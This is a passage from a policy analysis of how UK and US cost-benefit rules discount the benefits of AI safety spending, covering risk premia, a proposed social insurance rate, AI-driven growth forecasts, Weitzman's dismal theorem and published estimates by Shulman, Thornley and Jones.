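With μ at 1.25, an extra pound does about 80% as much good in the good year as it does today, and 132% as much in the bad year. Before any deduction for impatience, the good-year project is worth 0.5 × £100 × 0.80, or about £40, and the bad-year project about £66. For the same reason, households pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back in claims.

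The certainty equivalent of an uncertain benefit is the guaranteed payment that people would value just as highly. Here it is about £62 for the bad-year project and £38 for the good-year one. The two add up to £100 because someone who owned both projects would receive £100 whatever happened.

An appraiser can allow for this either by replacing the expected £50 with its certainty equivalent and discounting that at the riskless rate, or by keeping the expected £50 and changing the discount rate. Freeman and Groom accept either method in principle, but the change in the rate can be surprisingly large. With a riskless rate of 2%, the appraiser would have to discount the £50 at about −18% to value the bad-year project correctly.

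### Beta and the risk premium

Economists measure how closely a project's benefits follow the economy with a number called beta:

β = covariance of growth in benefits and growth in consumption ÷ variance of growth in consumption

If beta is 0.5, the project's benefits tend to be 0.5% higher when national consumption turns out 1% higher than expected. A commuter railway probably has a positive beta, because more people travel to work when more people have jobs. A project with a negative beta brings larger benefits in bad times. Beta enters the discount rate like this:

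Discount rate = riskless rate + (β × price of risk)

The price of risk is the extra yearly return society wants for bearing a risk with a beta of 1. Freeman and Groom put the beta of the average public project at 0.4 to 0.5, in line with the 0.45 that OMB used in 2023. They started from the 5-point gap between the returns on shares and on safe bonds, then reduced it because the government faces fewer frictions, such as taxes, than private investors. Their central estimate from market evidence was a 1.9% premium for the average project, which implies a price of risk a little over 4%.

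Economic theory gives a much smaller figure. In the standard model, the price of risk is μ multiplied by the variance of consumption growth. If that growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, its variance is 0.0004, and with μ at 1.25 the price of risk is 0.05%. Adding rare disasters to the model raises the premium for the average project to between 0.3% and 0.5%. Respondents to Freeman and Groom's survey suggested values closer to 1%, and governments with similar frameworks mostly use between 0% and 2%. The recommended 1% is a compromise between these sources.

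An argument by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind implies that the risk premium should be zero, because the government spreads each project's risk over so many taxpayers that no individual notices it. Freeman and Groom think that recent evidence makes this hard to support. Spreading a loss over the whole population helps little if the loss comes when everyone is already poorer.

Many of the experts Freeman and Groom consulted wanted a separate premium for each project. Freeman and Groom agree that this would be right in theory, because a single premium overvalues projects that pay off mainly in booms. But they found little good evidence on the betas of UK public projects, and they understand that departments in other countries often ignore official lists of betas, even when using them would lower their discount rate. A UK department could still ask for its own premium if it had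 strong evidence and the project justified the work. DSIT would struggle to provide that evidence for AI safety, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a beta.

### The proposed rate for social insurance

Freeman and Groom therefore proposed a standard exception for public interventions "designed to mitigate severe downside systemic risks to society", whose benefits are highest when the economy is in acute decline. Their main examples are pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism measures meant to avert the largest attacks. They also mention investments that protect society in wartime, and note that climate economists have long used the same logic to justify cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

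These projects would get a risk premium of −0.5% at every horizon:

| Years from now | Standard projects | Social insurance projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31 to 75 | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76 to 125 | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Later | Explicit welfare analysis | Explicit welfare analysis |

Under the proposed schedule, £100 arriving in ten years is worth £86 today instead of £74. If it arrives in fifty years, it is worth £52 today instead of £25, and if it arrives in a century, £34 instead of £8.

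A department would need the Treasury's explicit consent to use the lower rates, and Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to give it only in exceptional circumstances. That condition matters because almost any department can describe some of its work as protection against a crisis.

The premium of −0.5% is small for a project that pays off only in disasters. If a beta of 0.45 carries a premium of 1%, the price of risk is about 2.2%, so a premium of −0.5% implies a beta of only about −0.2.

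### Whether the Treasury adopted it

The 1.5% rate may not be in force. The University of York reports that the chancellor announced other amendments alongside the 3% headline rate, and the social insurance rate may be one of them. HM Treasury refers only to "changes to the approach to discounting" in its note on the October edition of the Green Book.

Officials should treat 1.5% as a recommendation unless they find it in the revised guidance or in the formal response on HM Treasury's page for the review.

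### What the actuaries said

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the UK's professional body for specialists in financial risk, welcomed the idea before the government responded. In an August 2026 blog post, *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, the IFoA's Green Book group called social insurance one of the review's most interesting proposals and said it deserved further attention. The group argued that conventional measures of economic return may miss the value of reducing losses and keeping essential services running in a crisis.

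The IFoA group's examples include flood defences, climate adaptation, more resilient infrastructure and public health preparedness. This list is broader than Freeman and Groom's, and some of it may not fit their definition. A flood in one river valley can ruin thousands of households while national consumption barely changes. Defences against it are valuable in a local disaster, but their beta is close to zero, which supports a discount rate of about 2% rather than 1.5%. Officials can still give extra weight to the flooded households' losses when they estimate the benefits.

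An AI system that helps criminals rob one company causes a private loss, whereas one that disables the payment network for weeks harms the whole economy. Only protection against the second kind of event resembles social insurance.

The actuaries also favour scenario analysis and stress tests for projects that could transform society, though they accept that practical, consistent methods are hard to develop. A stress test would suit a programme for responding to AI incidents, because officials could compare how well hospitals and banks would handle the same attack with and without the programme.

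### Preventing a disaster and softening one

On the face of it, AI safety spending fits Freeman and Groom's definition well. It is meant to reduce severe losses to society as a whole, and in most years it brings little visible benefit. Their counter-terrorism example also suggests that a programme can qualify by preventing a disaster, even if it doesn't help people through one.

Prevention and insurance are economically different. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, from self-protection, which makes the loss less likely. A sprinkler is self-insurance against fire, while replacing faulty wiring is self-protection. For AI, keeping offline backups of bank records is self-insurance, and finding a way to stop an AI system from attacking banks is self-protection.

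The distinction affects how much extra weight the benefit should get. In the earlier example, a disaster halves everyone's consumption and μ is 1.25, so an extra pound does 2.38 times as much good as in a normal year. A programme that gives people slightly more to live on in that disaster should therefore have its benefit multiplied by the full 2.38.

A programme that prevents the disaster saves all the consumption that people would have lost. The first pounds lost would be worth about £1 each in normal-year terms, but the value of each further pound would rise as people became poorer, reaching £2.38 for the last. The average over the whole loss is £1.51 per pound lost.

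An appraiser has to compare these weights with the value of a benefit that arrives whether or not there is a disaster:

| Benefit averaging £1 | Value if the chance of disaster is 1% | Value if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to arrive | £1.01 | £1.69 |
| Prevents some of the expected loss | £1.51 | £1.51 |
| Softens the disaster slightly | £2.38 | £2.38 |

Prevention is worth about 50% more than a certain benefit of the same average size when the chance of disaster is 1%, but less than that benefit when the chance is 50%. At 50%, a small cut in the probability still leaves people facing a high risk of disaster, and they would rather have a pound that is sure to be there if the disaster comes. On these assumptions, the two are worth the same when the chance is about 37%.

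Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that greater risk aversion always increases spending on self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but can decrease spending on self-protection, which reduces the probability of a loss. For AI safety, this possible decrease matters only to someone who thinks catastrophe is quite likely. At low probabilities, preventing a survivable economic disaster deserves some extra weight for risk aversion, though less than limiting the damage from one.

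### Lives need less of an adjustment than money

These weights apply to benefits measured in money. Most of the benefit in a catastrophe appraisal usually comes from lives saved, and the value officials put on a life depends on people's incomes.

If η, the income elasticity of the money value of saving a life, is 1, halving consumption also halves what people would pay for safety. An extra pound does 2.38 times as much good in the disaster, but each life saved has half its normal money value, so the overall weight on a life saved is 2.38 × 0.5, or about 1.19. An official who multiplied the normal value of £2.264 million by 2.38 would in effect treat a death in a disaster as more than twice as bad as a death in an ordinary year.

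If the programme prevents the disaster altogether, there is even less reason for an adjustment. The people it saves keep their normal incomes, so the official can use the normal value of a life. The insurance argument therefore matters little for the hypothetical programme that saves 100 lives on average. It matters more for benefits that the simple version of that example leaves out, such as preventing the collapse of trade or power supplies.

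### Extinction and prosperity

Insurance is valuable because someone survives to use the payout. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left for whom an extra pound was worth more than usual, so a weight based on low consumption could not apply. Freeman and Groom's examples are disasters that most people would normally survive.

Preventing extinction may still be extremely valuable, because it saves all the welfare that people would otherwise lose. But its benefits arrive in futures where society continues, and those futures may be prosperous, so calling the programme insurance does not strengthen the case for a low discount rate. That case has to rest on how the official treats impatience and the remaining risks of extinction.

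Some safety work would pay off mainly in very good times. Better methods for controlling AI might allow hospitals and factories to use systems that would otherwise be too dangerous. If AI then made people five times richer, an extra pound would do only about 13% as much good as it does now. Raising someone's consumption from £20,000 to £100,000 is a gain of £80,000, but it would add only about £26,500 of welfare, measured by the good an extra pound does now. These benefits have a positive beta, so an official should discount them at a rate above the riskless rate.

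One research project could prevent a survivable disaster, prevent extinction and help create a boom. A single beta cannot describe it well, because its benefits would move in opposite directions in different futures. Freeman and Groom advise explicit welfare analysis for the most complex projects, and that approach suits such research better than any fixed premium.

### Which AI safety spending qualifies

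Government programmes often combine several activities under the name of AI safety. They differ in how well they fit the definition:

| Spending | Main effect | Case for the social insurance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response and resilience | Reduces the losses from a disaster | Strong if the disaster would harm the whole economy |
| Alignment research | Makes a disaster less likely | Mixed |
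| Evaluations | Help people decide what to do | Depends on the decisions |

Incident response includes emergency teams, spare computing capacity and plans for running essential services by hand. It has the clearest claim to count as insurance, because people would use it when national output had fallen. The UK government also announced defences against biological threats alongside its AI security funding. These are even closer to Freeman and Groom's example of pandemic preparedness, whether or not AI helped to create the pathogen.

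Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. It is mostly prevention, so it deserves a smaller adjustment than incident response, even if the disaster would be survivable. It may also make commercial AI products more useful, and this benefit will probably be largest when the economy is booming. Freeman and Groom say the standard rate can substantially undervalue a project whose benefits "overwhelmingly" arise in bad times, but DSIT would have difficulty showing that alignment research meets this condition.

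Evaluations test what AI systems can do and how they behave. They reduce risk only if somebody acts on the results. For example, a developer might delay a dangerous system, which helps to prevent a disaster, or a hospital might prepare for a type of attack that a test revealed, which helps to limit the harm if one occurs. Companies may also use the results to choose better products, which is an ordinary commercial benefit.

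The AI Security Institute both tests systems and develops ways to make them safer, so a single discount rate for its entire budget would be crude. If the Treasury agreed, officials could discount each stream of benefits separately. For example, an evaluation programme might bring two kinds of benefit in ten years' time: £50 million of ordinary benefits and £50 million of expected benefits in the event of a national disaster. Discounting the ordinary part at 3% and the disaster part at 1.5% gives a present value of about £80 million, compared with about £74 million if both are discounted at 3%.

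Splitting the benefits would also make it harder for a department to use one small part of a programme to justify a low rate for all of it. But officials would have to estimate how much each part contributes, which could take more effort than a £6 million difference justifies.

### Certainty equivalents in the US rules

In the 2023 version of Circular A-4, OMB allowed agencies to adjust for risk by converting uncertain benefits into certainty equivalents and then discounting them at 2%. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) explains that this rate comes from government bonds. These bonds carry almost no risk of default, so the rate suits benefits that an analyst has already adjusted for risk.

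Adjusting the benefits for risk can give a very different result from lowering the discount rate. Suppose a regulation prevents $100 million of expected economic losses in ten years, from a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening that year and would halve consumption. On the assumptions used above, the certainty equivalent is about $149 million, which is worth $122 million today at 2%. Discounting the expected $100 million at Freeman and Groom's 1.5% gives only $86 million.

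The half-point reduction below the riskless rate would take about eighty years to add as much as the certainty equivalent adds at once. Changing the discount rate works best for a risk that builds up steadily. A certainty equivalent can reflect how bad a particular disaster would be, even one only a few years away, but the analyst has to estimate how poor it would make people. An appraiser who used both a certainty equivalent and the social insurance rate would count the same advantage twice.

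In 2025 OMB revoked the 2023 text and restored the 1992 version of A-94, which also mentions certainty equivalents as a possible adjustment for risk. In the 1992 version, OMB recognises that a project's correlation with national income can matter much more than how variable its benefits are. It advises agencies against changing the discount rate to reflect a particular project's special risks, which rules out the approach that Freeman and Groom proposed for the UK.

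An agency assessing a spending programme can therefore still replace the $100 million with $149 million, but it has to discount the result at 7%. That gives $76 million, compared with $51 million without the adjustment. The combination is awkward because the 7% rate already includes the compensation private investors demand for risk. The agency would credit the programme for paying off in bad times but discount it at a rate suited to projects that pay off in good times.

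## When AI changes the growth forecast or the loss is too large for a standard rate

The UK's 3% discount rate rests on a forecast that consumption per person will grow by 1.5% a year. Advanced AI could make it grow much faster, and faster growth raises the rate. At 10% growth, the Ramsey rule with δ at 0.5% and μ at 1.25 gives 0.5% + (1.25 × 10%), or 13%. The table leaves out the adjustments for disasters and project risk:

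| Yearly growth | Discount rate | £100 in 10 years | £100 in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.4% | £79 | £49 |
| 3% | 4.25% | £66 | £29 |
| 10% | 13% | £29 | £2.60 |
| 30% | 38% | £4 | less than 1p |

After thirty years of 10% growth, people would consume 17 times as much as now, so an extra pound would do them very little good. Saving a life would lose less of its value, because richer people pay more for safety. If the value of a life rises in line with incomes, a life saved in year 30 is worth about 45% as much as one saved today at the 13% discount rate. If officials raise the discount rate but hold the value of a life constant, it is worth less than 3% as much. Officials therefore have to use the same growth forecast for both the discount rate and the value of a life.

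The appropriate discount rate also depends on who gets richer. Suppose everyone starts with the same consumption, and a tenth of the population then receives all the gains from AI. Average consumption may still rise 17-fold, but a pound shared equally among everyone does at least 90% as much good as before, since nine people in ten are no richer. The 13% rate would be far too high for a benefit shared equally.

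### What official forecasts imply

The OBR does not forecast a boom of this kind. In March 2025 it expected GDP per person to grow by 1.4% a year over the next five years, 1.7% in the 2030s and 1.4% after that, according to Freeman and Groom.

Estimates from outside government range more widely. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* cites a 2023 estimate by the economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani that AI could raise annual labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030.

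If the OBR raised its growth forecast by 1.5 percentage points and consumption growth rose by the same amount, Freeman and Groom's method would raise the UK headline rate from 3% to about 4.9%. A benefit of £100 in thirty years would then be worth £24 today instead of £41. They recommend an early review of the rate if growth forecasts change substantially, so the rate could rise before the next five-yearly review.

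In the United States, a higher growth forecast from the Congressional Budget Office would not change the 7% discount rate for spending programmes, because that rate is based on private returns.

### What interest rates might reveal about AI

If investors expected AI to transform the economy, interest rates should already reflect it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates would rise if investors expected AI to cause either a boom or extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die, and when they save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. With μ at 1 and impatience at 1%, growth of 30% a year implies a real interest rate of 31%. A yearly extinction risk of 1% would add about 1 percentage point.

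In the paper's data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to come before faster GDP growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries also showed a positive link between real rates and expected growth. But the bond observations overlap heavily, and no country in modern data has sustained growth of anything like 30% a year for decades.

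The paper began as a forum post, in which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

Several economists have questioned whether an AI boom would raise interest rates. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), argues that AI could bring much better goods, so that a future dollar would buy more satisfaction and people would save more. Chow and his co-authors had already accepted that new goods could break the link between interest rates and growth, though not the one between interest rates and extinction risk.

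Caleb Maresca makes a different objection in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the riskless rate falls to nearly zero. Households in the model can differ, so the people who buy safe bonds need not be the ones who gain from AI.

Evidence from AI news also goes against the simple prediction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases that led users of the forecasting site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

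Under a standard economic model, the average AI release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Other explanations require neither change. Kung and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* questions the pessimistic reading and suggests that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances, which makes its debt safer. The effect may also depend on the type of AI model. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall after companies release closed models but rise after releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

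AI news doesn't seem to explain the broader rise in interest rates either. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, estimate the real rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, but theirs fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI announcements. At the Federal Reserve, Michael Barr expects AI to push the rate up, while Kevin Warsh, the chair, thinks AI will hold down inflation and allow lower rates.

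An appraiser therefore cannot read a growth forecast for AI from bond yields. Basing the discount rate on yields could also be circular. If fear of extinction did raise yields, a greater danger would lead the government to give less weight to preventing it.

### Why uncertain growth makes the rate decline

Officials can average the discount factors for several possible growth rates rather than choose a single forecast. OMB did much the same with interest rates for its 2023 schedule. The economist Martin Weitzman pioneered this method in 1998.

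Suppose growth is equally likely to be 1.5% or 10% a year, and whichever it is lasts for good:

| £100 arriving in | Value with 1.5% growth | Value with 10% growth | Average | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | £79 | £29 | £54 | 6.3% |
| 30 years | £49 | £2.60 | £26 | 4.6% |
| 50 years | £31 | £0.22 | £16 | 3.8% |
| 100 years | £9.60 | almost nothing | £4.80 | 3.1% |

The two discount rates average 7.7%, but the equivalent rate over a century is only 3.1%. Almost all of the value comes from the slow-growth future, so the possibility of a boom can reduce the total by about half at most. Similarly, a 10% chance of a boom cannot reduce the value of a fixed benefit by more than about 10%.

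This also limits what can be inferred from long-term interest rates. On the same assumptions, a 10% chance of the boom would raise the thirty-year rate by only about a third of a percentage point, and a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years would raise it by about as much. A low yield is good evidence against a near-certain boom, but it is consistent with either a 10% chance or no chance.

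The discount rate declines with the time horizon only if growth is persistent, because good and bad years would mostly cancel out if each year's growth were independent of the last. Freeman and Groom found almost no correlation between one year's consumption growth and the next year's in UK data for 1948 to 2024. Their declining schedule relies instead on the possibility that the economy moves into a long period of slower growth. They did not include an AI boom, which would raise the rate more for early years than for later ones and make the schedule steeper.

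To value lives saved, officials have to discount the value of a life within each future before averaging across futures. If the value of a life rises in line with incomes, a life saved in year 30 is worth 77% of its starting value in the slow future and 45% in the boom, or 61% on average. An official who first averaged the future values of a life and then applied the average discount factor would get 247%, about four times the correct figure, because this method applies a discount factor that comes mostly from the slow future to the very high value of a life in the boom.

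### Losses that are large relative to the economy

Even with the right growth forecast, a present value assumes that a loss a thousand times larger is a thousand times worse. That is nearly true for small losses. It fails for large ones, because each further pound lost hurts more as people get poorer. With μ at 1.25, the average harm per pound lost rises like this:

| Share of consumption lost | Harm per £1 lost, in normal-year pounds |
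|---|---|
| 1% | £1.01 |
| 10% | £1.07 |
| 50% | £1.51 |
| 90% | £3.46 |
| 99% | £8.74 |

Freeman and Groom examine the same problem for benefits. With μ at 2, a project's present value is more than 10% too high once the project adds over 5.6% to national consumption. They put that threshold at £77 trillion a year, but their figures give £77 billion. Few public projects are that large, but a severe AI catastrophe could easily cause a loss of that size.

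The value of a life has a similar limit. At HSE's figure of £2.264 million, removing a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is worth £226 to each person. At the same value per unit of risk, removing a 50% risk would be worth £1.13 million to each person, which is more than most people could pay. Officials can use the standard value for a programme that slightly reduces the probability of a catastrophe, but not for one that removes most of a very large risk.

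### The dismal theorem

The harm per pound in the table keeps rising as the loss approaches 100%. In 2009 Weitzman showed that this can make the expected value of a guaranteed future pound infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance that consumption falls by 90%. With μ at 1.25, an extra pound would then do about 18 times as much good as now, which adds 0.01 × 18, or £0.18, to the expected value of a guaranteed pound. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a 99% fall, after which an extra pound would do 316 times as much good, adds £0.32. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a 99.9% fall adds £0.56. Each disaster is ten times less likely than the one before but adds more, so if the pattern continues, the total has no limit.

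If each disaster were instead a hundred times less likely than the last, the amounts would shrink and the total would be small. The total depends on how quickly the probabilities fall, and nobody has enough data on extreme disasters to know. Weitzman argued that this ignorance itself keeps the probabilities from falling quickly. An analyst who has to estimate the variability of growth from limited data must allow for the chance that growth is much more variable than it has looked.

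Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost everything today to secure a little more for the worst futures. Weitzman did not recommend that. He wanted economists to admit that their results might depend mainly on how they treated extreme outcomes.

Robert Pindyck objected in 2011 that an extra pound cannot be infinitely valuable, however poor people are. Capping its value makes the total finite, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. In the example, the disasters add £0.53 if the value of a pound stops rising once consumption has fallen by 99%, and £1.12 if it stops rising after a 99.9% fall.

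William Nordhaus argued, also in 2011, that the theorem holds only in special cases, because it needs both probabilities that fall slowly and a last pound of unlimited value. Another problem is that the theorem would apply equally to asteroids, engineered diseases and AI, and a government cannot spend everything on each of them.

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange pointed out in 2014 that an infinite value for the first guaranteed pound does not justify unlimited spending. Once society has secured a small amount for the worst case, consumption can no longer fall to zero, so the value of the next pound is finite.

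These objections refute the claim that any cost is justified, but not Weitzman's warning about sensitivity, which applies strongly to AI. An official who assumes that the worst possible outcome is a deep recession has determined much of the answer before choosing a discount rate.

### Several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck (2015) also show that a programme can pass a cost-benefit test on its own and still be a mistake to fund alongside others.

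Suppose two dangers each threaten to make society much poorer, and people would give up 30% of their consumption for ever to remove either one. To remove both, they would give up less than 60%, because the second sacrifice comes out of a smaller income. With μ at 2, Martin and Pindyck's model gives 46%. Suppose also that removing each danger costs 25% of consumption for ever. Each programme is worthwhile on its own, since 30% is more than 25%. After costs, removing one danger makes society as well off as a 7% rise in consumption would, but removing both is worth only 4.5%. The government should therefore remove only one.

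This effect arises only when costs are large. The AI Security Institute's £60 million a year is less than 0.01% of UK consumption, so funding it hardly changes what the country can afford to spend on pandemics. A long ban on advanced AI could cost several per cent of national income, and the government would have to weigh that alongside its other large commitments. In the earlier example of two dangers that could each end society, the effect was the opposite, and removing both was worth more than the sum of the gains from removing each alone. Officials therefore cannot correct separate appraisals with a single standard adjustment.

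### Explicit welfare analysis for AI

Freeman and Groom reject a special discount rate for transformational projects and advise explicit welfare analysis for the largest projects. CETEx also rejects a special rate in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, and prefers a single lower rate for everything.

For AI, officials would start by describing a few possible futures and estimating consumption in each. They would then convert consumption into welfare. With μ at 1.25, one suitable formula is:

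Welfare per person per year = 6.8 − 4 ÷ c^0.25

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and the unit of welfare is the good done by one year's average consumption today. The 6.8 sets the value of being alive so that a year of life now is worth 2.8 times a year's consumption, which matches the health department's figure of £70,000 if average consumption is £25,000.

| Possible future in thirty years | Consumption (today = 1) | Welfare per person per year |
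|---|---|---|
| AI boom, 10% growth | 17.4 | 4.8 |
| Ordinary growth, 1.5% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Disaster that halves today's consumption | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extinction | none | 0 |

The boom makes people 17 times richer but raises welfare by only about 70% from its current level of 2.8. Extinction would still destroy 50% more welfare if it prevented a boom than if it prevented ordinary growth. Discounting a constant value of life at 13% would instead imply that the prospect of a boom makes future lives hardly worth saving.

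Officials would next estimate the probability of each future with and without the policy. Suppose a licensing law makes extinction less likely but lowers the chance of a boom by 1 percentage point, and ordinary growth becomes more likely by the total of the two reductions. Ordinary growth instead of a boom lowers welfare by 1.6 units, and ordinary growth instead of extinction raises it by 3.2, so the law is worthwhile in that year if it cuts the chance of extinction by at least half a percentage point. If a year of life were worth only £35,000, the cut would have to be about 0.9 percentage points. A full analysis would repeat this for every year, discount later welfare for impatience if ministers wanted that, and include the costs of the law.

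The probabilities are the weakest part of the method. Freeman and Groom list catastrophic AI among the dangers to which officials may be unable to assign meaningful probabilities. One alternative is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning how far it could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. Freeman and Groom note that such methods are complex and largely untested in government, and warn against using them just because a probability is hard to estimate.

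For irreversible outcomes such as extinction, they also recommend real options analysis, which puts a value on keeping choices open. Suppose a government can license a powerful AI system now or wait a year for test results. Waiting costs £10 billion in lost benefits. The system has a 1% chance of causing £5 trillion of irreversible damage, and the tests would detect the danger half the time. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of £25 billion, so it is worth the cost. A present value calculation comparing only licensing now with never licensing would leave out the option to wait.

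This is a lot of work for one research budget. Freeman and Groom also warn that when departments appraise parts of a very large project separately, they can miss benefits that fall between the parts. The Treasury could deal with both problems by commissioning one set of AI scenarios for every department to use when appraising safety research, licensing and defences against biological attack.

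## What published cost-benefit estimates assume and conclude

Several researchers have estimated how much governments should spend to prevent catastrophes, including those caused by AI. Most conclude that governments should spend far more than they do now. Their results depend mainly on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they assume spending can reduce that risk.

### Posner and Matheny

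Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to threats such as particle accelerator accidents in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He lowered the value of a life when the risk of death was very small. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of accelerators, rejects that adjustment, arguing that a life is worth the same however likely a person is to lose it. With a fixed value of $5 million per life, the study's calculation weighs strongly against accelerator projects.

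In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Matheny studied asteroid defence and counted all the future lives that extinction would prevent. The Lifeboat Foundation reports that he put the cost at about $2.50 per year of life saved, and AI Impacts reports that he assumed the defences would work half the time. The result depends mostly on the number of future people, so discounting their lives would raise the cost per year of life saved enormously. At a 3% annual discount rate, a life saved 500 years from now counts for less than a millionth of a life saved today.

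Matheny also concluded that the values ordinarily placed on a life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity expected to die out within a generation, as quoted in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020).

### Shulman and Thornley's programme

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply standard US methods to a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The measures they list would cost about $320 billion, and they use $400 billion as an upper limit. Nearly all the money goes to biological defences, such as vaccines and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion.

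The estimate assumes that the programme lowers the probability of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in it, so the programme saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

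Shulman and Thornley then discount at 7%, the current US rate for spending programmes. They assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. This gives $646 billion, well above the cost. The table shows how the benefit changes with other inputs:

| Cut in probability and value per life | At 7% | At 3% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points, $7 million | $65 billion | $95 billion | $104 billion |
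| 0.1 points, $7 million | $646 billion | $945 billion | $1.04 trillion |
| 0.5 points, $11.8 million | $5.5 trillion | $8.0 trillion | $8.9 trillion |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is the better estimate of the cut. With that estimate, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. Raising the cut from 0.1 to 0.5 points multiplies the benefit by five, a far larger effect than that of any change of discount rate in the table. In the top row, the programme fails the cost-benefit test at every discount rate.

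The programme also passes a cost-benefit test if the government counts only Americans who are already alive. They would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion. This slightly exceeds the programme's cost, even after A-94's supplementary 25% increase for the burden of taxation.

Shulman and Thornley do not say how much of the 0.1 percentage points comes from the AI spending, so an appraiser cannot conclude that this part passes a cost-benefit test. The biological defences might pass on their own. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. On their assumptions, $10 billion of AI spending pays for itself at a 7% discount rate if it lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, or by about 1 in 104,000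 at a 2% rate.

### Why they leave out the far future

Shulman and Thornley share the worry that giving future lives full weight would demand too much of people today. A government might have to raise taxes sharply and cut pensions and medical care to reduce risk by a tiny amount. Voters would reject such a policy, but governments already use cost-benefit analysis.

They also argue that the more demanding policy would reduce the risk of extinction only slightly more, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each new measure has less risk left to remove. For example, if the risk from engineered pathogens is 1%, and safer research and wastewater monitoring would each halve it, the first to be adopted would remove half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point.

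Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would undervalue shelters meant to help a few survivors rebuild civilisation, because the shelters would save few people alive today. Shulman and Thornley want governments to count what citizens would pay for such shelters out of concern for future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

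### Jones's share of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone and values a life at $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, this is somewhat more than 5% of GDP a year. That is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, so the right amount also depends on how much of the risk the spending removes.

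In his model, a single representative person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. AI then either kills everyone or never threatens them again. Spending reduces the risk like this:

Remaining risk = starting risk × (1 − a + a × (1 − e)^n)

Here a is the share of the risk that money can remove at all, e is the fraction of that share removed by spending one full year's GDP, and n is the number of years' worth of GDP spent. In his main case the starting risk is 1%, and a and e are both one half. Future generations count for nothing. Jones reports these results:

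| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| $5 million per life | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a starting risk between 0% and 2% and wide ranges for the other inputs. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third of them, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

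### A mismatch in Jones's units

Jones's inputs do not support these percentages. In the main case, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction in risk is worth only about $33,000 per person.

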